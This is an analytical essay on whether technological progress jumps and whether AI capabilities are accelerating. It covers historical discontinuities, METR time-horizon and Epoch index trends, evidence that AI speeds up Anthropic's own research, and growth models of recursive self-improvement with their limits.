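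Yudkowsky uses the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, to show how sensitive such a loop can be. Each neutron led to 1.0006 more on average, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long because the reaction depended on a small fraction of neutrons that emerge with a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough for the same multiplication, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth can therefore become far faster when each round takes less time, even if the gain per round stays the same.

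Nuclear weapons did not clearly produce a jump in explosive power per dollar. Grace calls the cost estimates very uncertain, but at first nuclear explosives do not seem to have been much cheaper than conventional ones.

The transatlantic telegraph is another case where the choice of measure matters. Before 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took over a week. The first cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours. *Historic trends in technological progress*, a collection of AI Impacts' results, reports a jump of 2,085 years for a 140-character message. But at that speed, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable failed after about a month. A second cable, in 1866, was fast enough to count as a further jump of 1,335 years.

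Steady progress can also cause a jump when a new technology overtakes an old one. Aeroplanes improved year by year, but could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. Alcock and Brown did this in 1919, travelling about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liners. People could have predicted this jump from the trends in aeroplanes' speed and range, but not from earlier records for crossing the ocean.

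### Which jumps count

The study doesn't show how common jumps are in technology generally, because many of its trends were suggested as examples of jumps. Discover reported that AI Impacts offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. About a third of the trends contained a large, robust jump, and Grace treats that share as an upper limit for ordinary technologies. Even in this sample, large, robust jumps accounted for only about 14% of total progress. The two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no substantial jumps.

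The number of jumps found also depends on which measures are chosen. Four of the ten large jumps came from three measures of speed across the Atlantic. Features of particular products, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, averaged 4.6 jumps of any kind per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. A builder can set a size record by making one enormous object that few people need, but it is harder to make a sudden gain on a measure that many people are already trying to improve.

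The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and never found enough passengers or cargo. British warships had been growing roughly hyperbolically, on a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. The Great Eastern was 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve, but about 400 years ahead of an exponential or linear trend in warship size. On many measures nobody built a larger ship for another forty years, so the hyperbolic growth ended in a long pause.

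Stagnation can also follow a jump in level. The tallest human structures grew from 5 to 13 metres over about seven thousand years. The Egyptians then built the 62.5-metre Pyramid of Djoser, and about a century later the tallest pyramid reached 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

In other cases, a jump marks the start of faster progress. A theory from 1957 seemed to rule out superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). In 1986 researchers found a new kind of material that worked at around that temperature. A related one worked above 90 kelvin the following year, and by 1988 the record was about 125. Faster progress lasted much longer for the brightness of artificial light, which increased by about half a percent a year until the 1940s and then by an average of 90% a year for the next 65 years,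 mostly because of lasers.

Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace suggests that a jump may therefore signal faster progress to come, but says this needs checking. Part of the link may come from how the study measures jumps, because when measurements are sparse, a lasting increase in the growth rate can look like a jump in level. Suppose a technology improves by 1% a year, then switches to 10% without any jump in level, and the next measurement comes ten years later. By then it has made 96 years' worth of progress at the old rate, so it appears to have jumped 86 years ahead.

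## AI capabilities from 2019 to 2026

AI Impacts examined two AI trends, chess and image recognition, each of which covers only one skill. Language models such as GPT-4 and Claude write software, solve mathematics problems and answer questions on almost any subject. A test that can distinguish between one year's models is often too easy for the next year's, so no single test can track their progress for long.

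Two scales track AI progress over several years. One measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, and the other combines many tests into one index. Progress on both sped up during 2024. A second speed-up seems to have begun at the AI company Anthropic in late 2025, and its main cause may be AI's own work on research.

### How long a task a model can complete

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and has measured or estimated how long each would take a skilled person. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person an hour, though the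 model may finish it in minutes.

The first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes, an increase of about six and a half doublings. The table shows METR's doubling times from January 2026 alongside those from its previous set of 170 tasks.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
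|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

A single change of pace is enough to produce the falling doubling times, because all three periods end on the same date and therefore include the newest models. The falling times don't by themselves show that growth is still accelerating.

Suppose the horizon doubled every 281 days until the start of 2024 and every 89 days after that. If models were spaced evenly from 2019 to the end of 2025, fitting a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons would give a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period and 108 days for the models since 2023. Now suppose instead that the pace of doubling rose smoothly by 47% a year. The doubling times fitted since 2019 and since 2024 would still be 196 and 89 days, and the one since 2023 would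 be 105 days. METR's actual estimate since 2023 is 131 days, with an uncertainty range of 107 to 161, which is too imprecise to distinguish between the two histories.

They differ much more in what they predict. During 2026 the horizon would grow about 17-fold after a single break, but about 150-fold on the smooth curve. Later estimates show no sign of the faster growth. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months for a stricter horizon, at which models succeed 80% of the time. In June Anthropic described a doubling "roughly every four months". Both doubling times are longer than METR's figure of 89 days, but they cover different periods and so do not directly update it.

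METR's measurements also depend on its modelling assumptions and its choice of tasks. In March 2026 it corrected the assumptions, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at the fastest pace in the table. The choice of tasks matters more. When METR changed its task set, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made growth since 2023 look faster.

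METR's measurements are least certain for the longest tasks. It timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. The range for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon is 170 to 729 minutes, or about two doublings. METR also has few tasks left that the newest models can't do, and it regards horizons above 16 hours as unreliable. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, had reached at least 16 hours. A few more doublings would have helped to show whether the pace was still rising, but METR's tasks could not measure them reliably.

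### One index from many tests

Tests of AI models usually become too easy within one to three years. To deal with this, the research institute Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on nearly 40 tests and links them through models that took more than one.

The linking works roughly as follows. Each model has an ability, θ, and each test has a difficulty, b, and a slope, a. The expected score is:

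1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If the slope is 1, a model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50% on it. A model one unit better scores 73%, and a model two units better scores 88%. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test, and a newer one scores 88% on the same test but only 50% on a hard test. If the latest model scores 88% on the hard test, it is four units better than the old one, even though the two have no test in common. Epoch AI then rescales the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

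The best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration. Epoch AI also found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizon in October 2024. A later analysis, with data up to September 2026, fits a straight line that rises 14 points a year from September 2024. Models without the new "reasoning" method improved by only 6 points a year.

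The later figure is slightly lower than the earlier one, which suggests that the pace stepped up and then held steady rather than continuing to rise after 2024.

Epoch AI warns that index values from before 2023 are very uncertain, and those values help determine the slower early rate. In its work on the method behind the index, Epoch AI also looked for a single breakpoint, though it acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous.

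A more basic objection is that a point on the index may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. *General capability*, a forum post on how to measure AI progress, compares the index to IQ, where nobody can show that the step from 115 to 130 represents the same difference in ability as the step from 85 to 100. On a different but equally reasonable scale, the steady 14 points a year might look like acceleration or slowdown.

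The choice of scale can't easily explain the whole break. Halving the size of every point above a certain score would straighten the bend in the record of best scores, but it would also shrink the gains of non-reasoning models in that range. Those models would still advance at less than half the speed of reasoning models.

### Testing eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests the shape of AI progress by comparing eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of capability. The measures are the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combination of several mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

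The team fitted each curve to the earlier data, forecast the next six months, added one more observation and repeated this. They also tried several ways of choosing which AI models to include, because a company that releases models more often can seem to improve faster when it has only split the same progress into smaller steps.

On three of the four measures, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, so these measures show both a jump in level and a step in the growth rate. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line did best.

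The result doesn't rule out smooth acceleration, because on any one measure several upward-bending curves forecast nearly as well as the two lines. But the two lines are fitted to models grouped by how they work, rather than by a date chosen to fit the bend.

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

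The date is five months later than the break Epoch AI found in its index. Either the break is hard to date precisely or something else had already sped up progress. Epoch AI admits that its division between reasoning and other models is imprecise. In the same few months, developers began to spend more computing power on each answer and to rely more on reinforcement learning, so the effects of these changes can't be separated in the data.

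Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of such problems. WeirdML, which showed no speedup, also involves programming, but it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for as much. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real speedup might not show up in its results. Progress on work that is hard to check may have sped up less, or not at all.

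Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies also grew faster, rising 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This could happen without either of the two main companies speeding up, because Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so Anthropic's share of the total rose. Todd points out that revenue pays for more computing power, which can improve the next models even if AI does not help with the research.

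### How much of the research AI does

AI is unlikely to have caused the 2024 speed-up by doing research, because GPT-4o, a leading model that spring, had a time horizon of between five and ten minutes in METR's various runs. By 2026 models could do much longer tasks, and Anthropic was publishing figures on how much of its own work AI did. The table collects these figures and the results of informal staff polls, all of which are self-reported.

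| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | Low single digits (%) before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Code merged per day | 2021–2024 level | 8 times as much in spring 2026 |
| AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity with AI | About 6 times, with Claude Mythos 5 | About 12 times in October 2026 |

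The figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how fast the work advances. A company could have AI write nearly all its code and still progress no faster than before if writing code had never limited its pace. The research share is also weaker evidence because Anthropic used its own models to judge which work Claude had led.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless estimated how much faster research must have become if Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code. Under one common economic assumption, research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If that share were a third, eight times as much code would produce twice as much research (8^(1/3) = 2). Kwa concludes that coding tools alone more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers could do. He assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before. If AI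 used twice as many lines for the same job, staff would have merged only four times as much useful code, and research output in this example would be about 1.6 times as high instead of twice. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

Staff estimates of productivity gains can also be hard to take literally. An earlier claim of a fourfold gain at Anthropic would mean that AI helped as much as letting every employee do four hours of work in one, including time spent in meetings and thinking. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes this as very unlikely.

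Even if individuals really became that much more productive, research would speed up by less. Suppose that half the time in a project goes on experiments that AI can't shorten, and that AI makes the other half four times as fast. The project then takes 62.5% as long as before, so research is 1.6 times as fast. If AI made that other half twelve times as fast, research would still be only about 1.85 times as fast. Staff who report twelvefold productivity can therefore be sincere, and even correct about some tasks, when the company's research as a whole is less than twice as fast.

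People may also misjudge how much they gain from AI. In a METR (2026) survey, respondents estimated that using AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that earlier studies had found gaps between how much faster people felt and how much faster they were.

Experiments can understate how much AI speeds up work. When METR (2026) tested software developers on tasks with and without AI, 30% to 50% of them said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI would have helped most on those tasks, so METR treats its measured speed-up as a probable lower limit.

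Evidence from OpenAI is less dramatic than Anthropic's figures. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in September 2026 that OpenAI's results on real research tasks had stayed flat while its models improved on standard tests.

### A test for acceleration caused by AI

Anthropic has set two conditions for saying that AI has dramatically sped up its progress, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). First, capabilities must improve at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI contributed much to research. Second, it must be plausible that AI's work on research caused the speedup, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

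Both parts are needed. The 2024 step nearly doubled the pace on Epoch AI's index, so it comes close to meeting the first part but would fail the second. AI could also do a great deal of research without meeting the first part if problems got harder as fast as researchers got help, as happened with computer chips.

The second part requires an estimate of what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe. An analyst has to estimate how much computing power, staff, data and unusual discoveries contributed, and see what remains. These inputs can explain a speed-up only if they grew faster than before. If computing power has always grown by the same percentage each year, that growth is already part of the old pace.

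Anthropic at first judged that it had not met the test. METR (2026) found that the argument in the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and too loosely worded to show much. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), which also says that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators. In September Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI.

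### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators at METR reached a different conclusion in November. For their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they spent eleven weeks examining the company's data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

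The main public evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that this estimate depends heavily on three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's earlier estimate, made without the newest models, was 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

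This helps to reconcile METR's finding with the straight line in Epoch AI's public data. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone are still consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that such a jump might be temporary, because Anthropic may simply have used an unusually large amount of computing power for the model. Later models would then fall back towards the old trend. METR's later data are evidence against this explanation for the year as a whole, since the unreleased models kept up the faster pace and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

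The size of the speed-up is much less certain than its existence. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analysed the scores, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two explanations METR considered for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than those of its rivals. A company can also speed up by catching up with its rivals, even if the best models overall keep improving at the same pace.

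The estimated speed-up also depends on the comparison period. METR says progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace were 20% higher than the one METR used, the speed-up would be about 1.6 times instead of 1.9 times.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace has doubled, progress without AI would now be about 1.2 times as fast as before. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but would not explain why it lasted. METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. If the pace was roughly steady over the following year, those causes must have faded while AI's contribution grew by about the same amount. That is possible, but it is more complicated than a history in which AI took over the work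 and progress doubled.

Readers can't check this part of the argument, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that showing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a road map for going faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said it is "hard to say exactly how much". METR had access to the removed evidence, but its researchers were unsure how to interpret it, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within the team.

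METR treats the staff's twelvefold productivity estimates as very weak evidence. Its interviews suggest that AI mainly assists researchers and can't yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training. The doubling is therefore not a case of AI systems designing their successors without people.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July. Anthropic has moved closer to METR's view. In the filing for its planned stock market listing, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met that definition.

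Judging by public evidence, Anthropic's progress has probably sped up since late 2025, and AI has probably caused some of the increase. It is much less certain that AI alone has doubled the pace. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, which would be an 80% increase in pace, less than the 100% needed to double it.

The calculation also compares only two average speeds, before and after October 2025. It can't show whether the pace rose once and then held, or kept rising during the past year, as it should if each model were helping to build the next one faster. In a September 2026 calibration, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimated that this feedback was getting stronger but was still too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself.

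## When AI that improves AI would accelerate

Cunningham and colleagues used an extension of Charles Jones's equation for ideas to estimate how strongly AI speeds up its own development. If AI systems do the research, each improvement also enlarges the research workforce. Progress then accelerates only if the workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

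### Replacing researchers with computing power

Ord writes Jones's equation as:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much work it does with a given amount of computing power. L is research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make only about 1.5 times as much progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.3, each doubling of efficiency lowers the percentage growth rate by 19% unless more researchers join.

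Now suppose that AI does all the research. The labour available is L = C·A, where C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many of them. Substituting C·A for L gives:

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

When C is fixed, this is the general growth equation with B = λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is smaller. The table shows one case of each. In both, λ is 0.6 and efficiency takes a year to double the first time.

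| | β = 0.3 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent, 1 + λ − β | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | 19% less | 15% more |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 8 weeks | 3.5 years |
| Time for all ten | 4.7 years | 20 years |
| Finite-time singularity | after 5.3 years | none |

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses Ajeya Cotra's names for these outcomes, "foom" and "fizzle". AI labour still helps in the second case. Each doubling would take 15% longer than the last, compared with 74% longer for a fixed human workforce facing the same problems.

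A fizzle also depends on nobody adding chips. If computing power in the second case doubled every year, efficiency would settle into exponential growth, doubling three times a year.

Ord points out that this equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, with AI researchers becoming more numerous but no cleverer. They could also work on making better AI researchers, so the real loop might be stronger than in the equation.

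### How this loop differs from the population loop

In Kremer's loop, better technology supported a larger population, which in turn improved technology. The loop weakened when richer people chose to have fewer children. The AI loop doesn't depend on that choice, because more efficient AI lets the same chips run more AI researchers, and new copies need no childhood or schooling. But people still decide whether to run more researchers, since a company can use the freed chips to serve customers instead.

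In another respect the population loop was stronger. In Kremer's simple model, population rose with the cube of technology, whereas the number of AI researchers on a fixed set of chips rises only in proportion to their efficiency. If labour rose with the cube of A in the table's second case, the exponent would be 2 instead of 0.8, and the fizzle would become a rapid acceleration. Human history could therefore accelerate despite sharply diminishing returns to research, whereas AI software on a fixed set of chips needs much better returns. (Technology in Kremer's model and software efficiency are different quantities, so this compares only how the loops work.)

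### Estimates of the returns to software research

Progress accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, so researchers try to estimate this ratio, which they call the returns to research. If efficiency and research effort have both grown exponentially for a long time, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) has its best software data for Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers record how much each new version improves its rating. The paper converts these gains into the extra computing power that would have had the same effect, and measures research effort by the number of tests developers ran each day.

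Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. But neither grew steadily. Efficiency jumped in 2020, for example, when the developers added a neural network to judge positions. A statistical model that allows for jumps and for changes in effort gave an r of only 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. With that r and the team's estimates of λ and β, each doubling of efficiency would take about 6% longer than the last.

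For four other kinds of software, the team had only an average rate of improvement and the number of people publishing on the subject. They started with a very wide range of possible values and updated it using this single observation.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
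| Solvers for logic puzzles (SAT) | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the range for logic solvers excludes values below 1. That estimate relies on a two-year doubling time, which Erdil and colleagues inferred by combining Moore's law with another group's statement that better software had helped these solvers at least as much as better hardware. The equation requires the computing power needed to run AI researchers, but the vision figure in the first two rows measures the computing power needed for training, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much experience a program needs. Epoch AI gives most weight to the chess estimate.

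Erdil and colleagues estimated an r of about 0.25 for the whole US economy, using data from Bloom and colleagues' study of research productivity. But they could not show from these data that the number of researchers affected productivity at all. The two series rose together so closely that 66 yearly observations gave about as much information about λ and β separately as three unrelated ones would.

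Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth reached a more confident conclusion in 2025. According to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought's summary of their report, AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which puts r above 1. They infer that fully automating AI research could produce dramatically better systems within months, even with no new chips.

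A serious weakness of such estimates is that the human researchers behind past improvements also had rapidly growing computing power for experiments. An estimate that credits all the progress to the researchers will exaggerate what more labour could achieve without more chips. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds suggestive but highly uncertain evidence of increasing returns, and recommends targeted experiments. In one that Cunningham and colleagues describe, companies would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. As a cheaper substitute, they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

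### Fifteen percent per index point

Cunningham and colleagues state the condition for self-sustaining acceleration more generally. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1% rise in efficiency raises the yearly improvement in efficiency by more than 1%, with human labour, computing power and other outside inputs held fixed. The percentage by which the yearly improvement rises is the total elasticity, which is the exponent 1 + λ − β in Ord's version of Jones's equation.

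In more complicated models, better software can affect later progress by several routes. The strength of each route is the product of the elasticities along it. If 1% more efficiency raised AI capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability raised the yearly improvement by 0.8%, that route would contribute 0.4 to the total elasticity, which is the sum over all routes.

To quantify the condition, the team measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that software efficiency and research inputs had both been tripling every year, which makes r equal to 1. Research effort must then triple each time efficiency triples, or progress will slow down. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index, so each point must raise effective research effort by about 15%.

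For comparison, the team looked at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Early studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster, so the team assumed no gain at the start. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point.

The 9% figure is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain in October 2026, but even that would average only about 10% per point if the index had risen by 15 points a year since February 2025.

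However, the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average would not show. If each of the first eight points had raised productivity by 1%, each of the last eight would have had to raise it by about 18% to give a fourfold gain overall, and the loop would already have passed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

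The threshold is no more certain than the 9%. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software efficiency has grown tenfold a year. With the other assumptions unchanged, that rate would lower the threshold to about 7% per point and reverse their conclusion. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress nearly tenfold.

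Faster growth in research inputs would have the opposite effect. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total inputs grew fivefold a year while efficiency only tripled, the threshold would be about 23%.

### When AI also pays for more chips

The condition so far assumes fixed computing power, but better AI brings in money that can buy more of it. Cunningham and colleagues combine the two feedback loops using a 2026 paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. Because the loops' strengths add up, progress can accelerate even if neither loop is strong enough alone.

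At 9% per index point, the research loop has a strength of about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is the threshold. To reach the threshold, the economic loop would have to add the other 0.4. If purchases of computing power rise in proportion to income, income would have to rise by about 6% per index point.

AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, while the index has risen by about 15 points a year. If better models had caused all the revenue growth, each point would have added 7% or 8% to revenue, and the two loops together would just exceed the threshold. This estimate is generous, because some of the growth must come from customers starting to use AI that already existed, and investors still pay for much of what the companies spend. Cunningham and colleagues also expect economic loops to be slower than software ones, partly because companies have to build data centres. Local opposition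 led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### What could weaken the loop

Even a loop that passes the threshold may later drop below it, because its elasticities can fall as some inputs become scarce. The most discussed of these inputs is computing power for experiments. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and the rest to the final training of models. Even a million AI researchers would have to wait for chips to test their ideas on. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, which suggests that researchers needed better hardware to find better software.

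Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed set of chips can run more and more of them. That helps most if small experiments predict what will work in large models. But Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that the efficiency of pretraining, a model's initial training on large amounts of data, has improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale and only 1.5 at small scale. If many improvements help only in large training runs, better ideas will eventually be of little use without more chips. Researchers may have found that kind of improvement because computing power was growing quickly and they were looking for ways to use it. With a fixed supply, they might look for improvements that work at small scale.

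Data may be another limit. Epoch AI's review suggests that better data rather than cleverer algorithms may account for most software progress. Some of these gains, such as those from filtering poor text out of training data, may be available only once. AI could help more with creating new practice problems for reinforcement learning, which Cunningham and colleagues think developers are only beginning to do well.

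Human labour remains a limit as long as AI can do only parts of the research. METR tested AI agents on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to produce "growth spurts". Suppose that training a model consists of two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, but making it 100 times as efficient cuts the total only to 50.5. Overall efficiency rises quickly at first but can never double unless the other process also improves.

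A loop could also accelerate progress in the narrow skills that AI research needs but in little else. AI might become far better at optimising programs, where a computer can check the result, while its judgement in business or medicine improved at the old pace. Economic growth would then accelerate much less.

### Why the length of each round matters

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help with its successor. Ord calls this period the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can reach a singularity.

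Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year. If improvement is continuous, A becomes infinite after exactly one year. Now suppose instead that A² is added to A in one step at the end of each year. A then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, and the doubling time averages about a month in the fifth year. But A never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of steps fit into any finite period.

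A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the rounds must get shorter without limit, and quickly enough. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on shrink too slowly, so there is no singularity however much each round adds. If each round is half as long as the last, A becomes infinite in a finite time even if each round adds only a fixed amount.

When each round of improvement takes time, strong feedback normally produces superexponential growth without a singularity. A total elasticity above one is evidence that growth is accelerating now, but whether a singularity follows depends on how far and how fast the time per round can fall.

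### Solomonoff's series with a floor

In Ray Solomonoff's 1985 thought experiment, computers double their own speed in two years, then in one year, then in six months and so on, which meets the condition for a singularity.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds could keep shrinking like this. An AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but such quick feedback loops improve only a small part of what makes a better researcher. Designing a better pretraining method takes months, and replacing the most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. AI may shorten all of these times, but each probably has a minimum.

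The next table adds a minimum of three months per round to Solomonoff's series.

| Round | Computer speed afterwards | Years elapsed, no minimum | Years elapsed, three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 times | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 times | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 times | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 times | 3.875 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 times | 3.94 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 3.996 | 5.25 |

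The histories with and without a minimum are identical for the first 3.75 years, so in both cases a curve that reaches infinity at year 4 would fit the first four rounds perfectly. With the minimum, computers are 32 times as fast after four years as at the start. Their speed then doubles every three months, which is ordinary exponential growth.

If computer speed had doubled every two years for decades beforehand, the episode would later look like a step from one steady growth rate to another eight times as high. Hanson's growth modes follow this pattern, though his steps were much larger. The minimum round would have to be about five days to match the 144-fold step from farming to industry in his fit.

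In the example, each year after the step brings as much progress as eight years did before it. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. A forum post with the same title, about the same work, puts the chance of more than ten years of progress at about 20%. Both estimates are guesses and count only improvements to software.

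Ord expects any faster growth to level off eventually, as algorithms or chips approach the best possible design or as AI runs out of useful training data. This could happen well short of perfect intelligence.

Even so, a capability measure could reach infinity. An AI system that became perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR uses would have an infinite time horizon, because it would never fail, however long the task. It might still be worse than people at learning new skills or at work the tasks don't cover.

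Ord suggests that AI companies could be required to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. In the example, capability doubles in the fifth round as it did in the fourth, and the only sign that the acceleration has ended is that the round takes three months again.

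## How forecasters argue from these records

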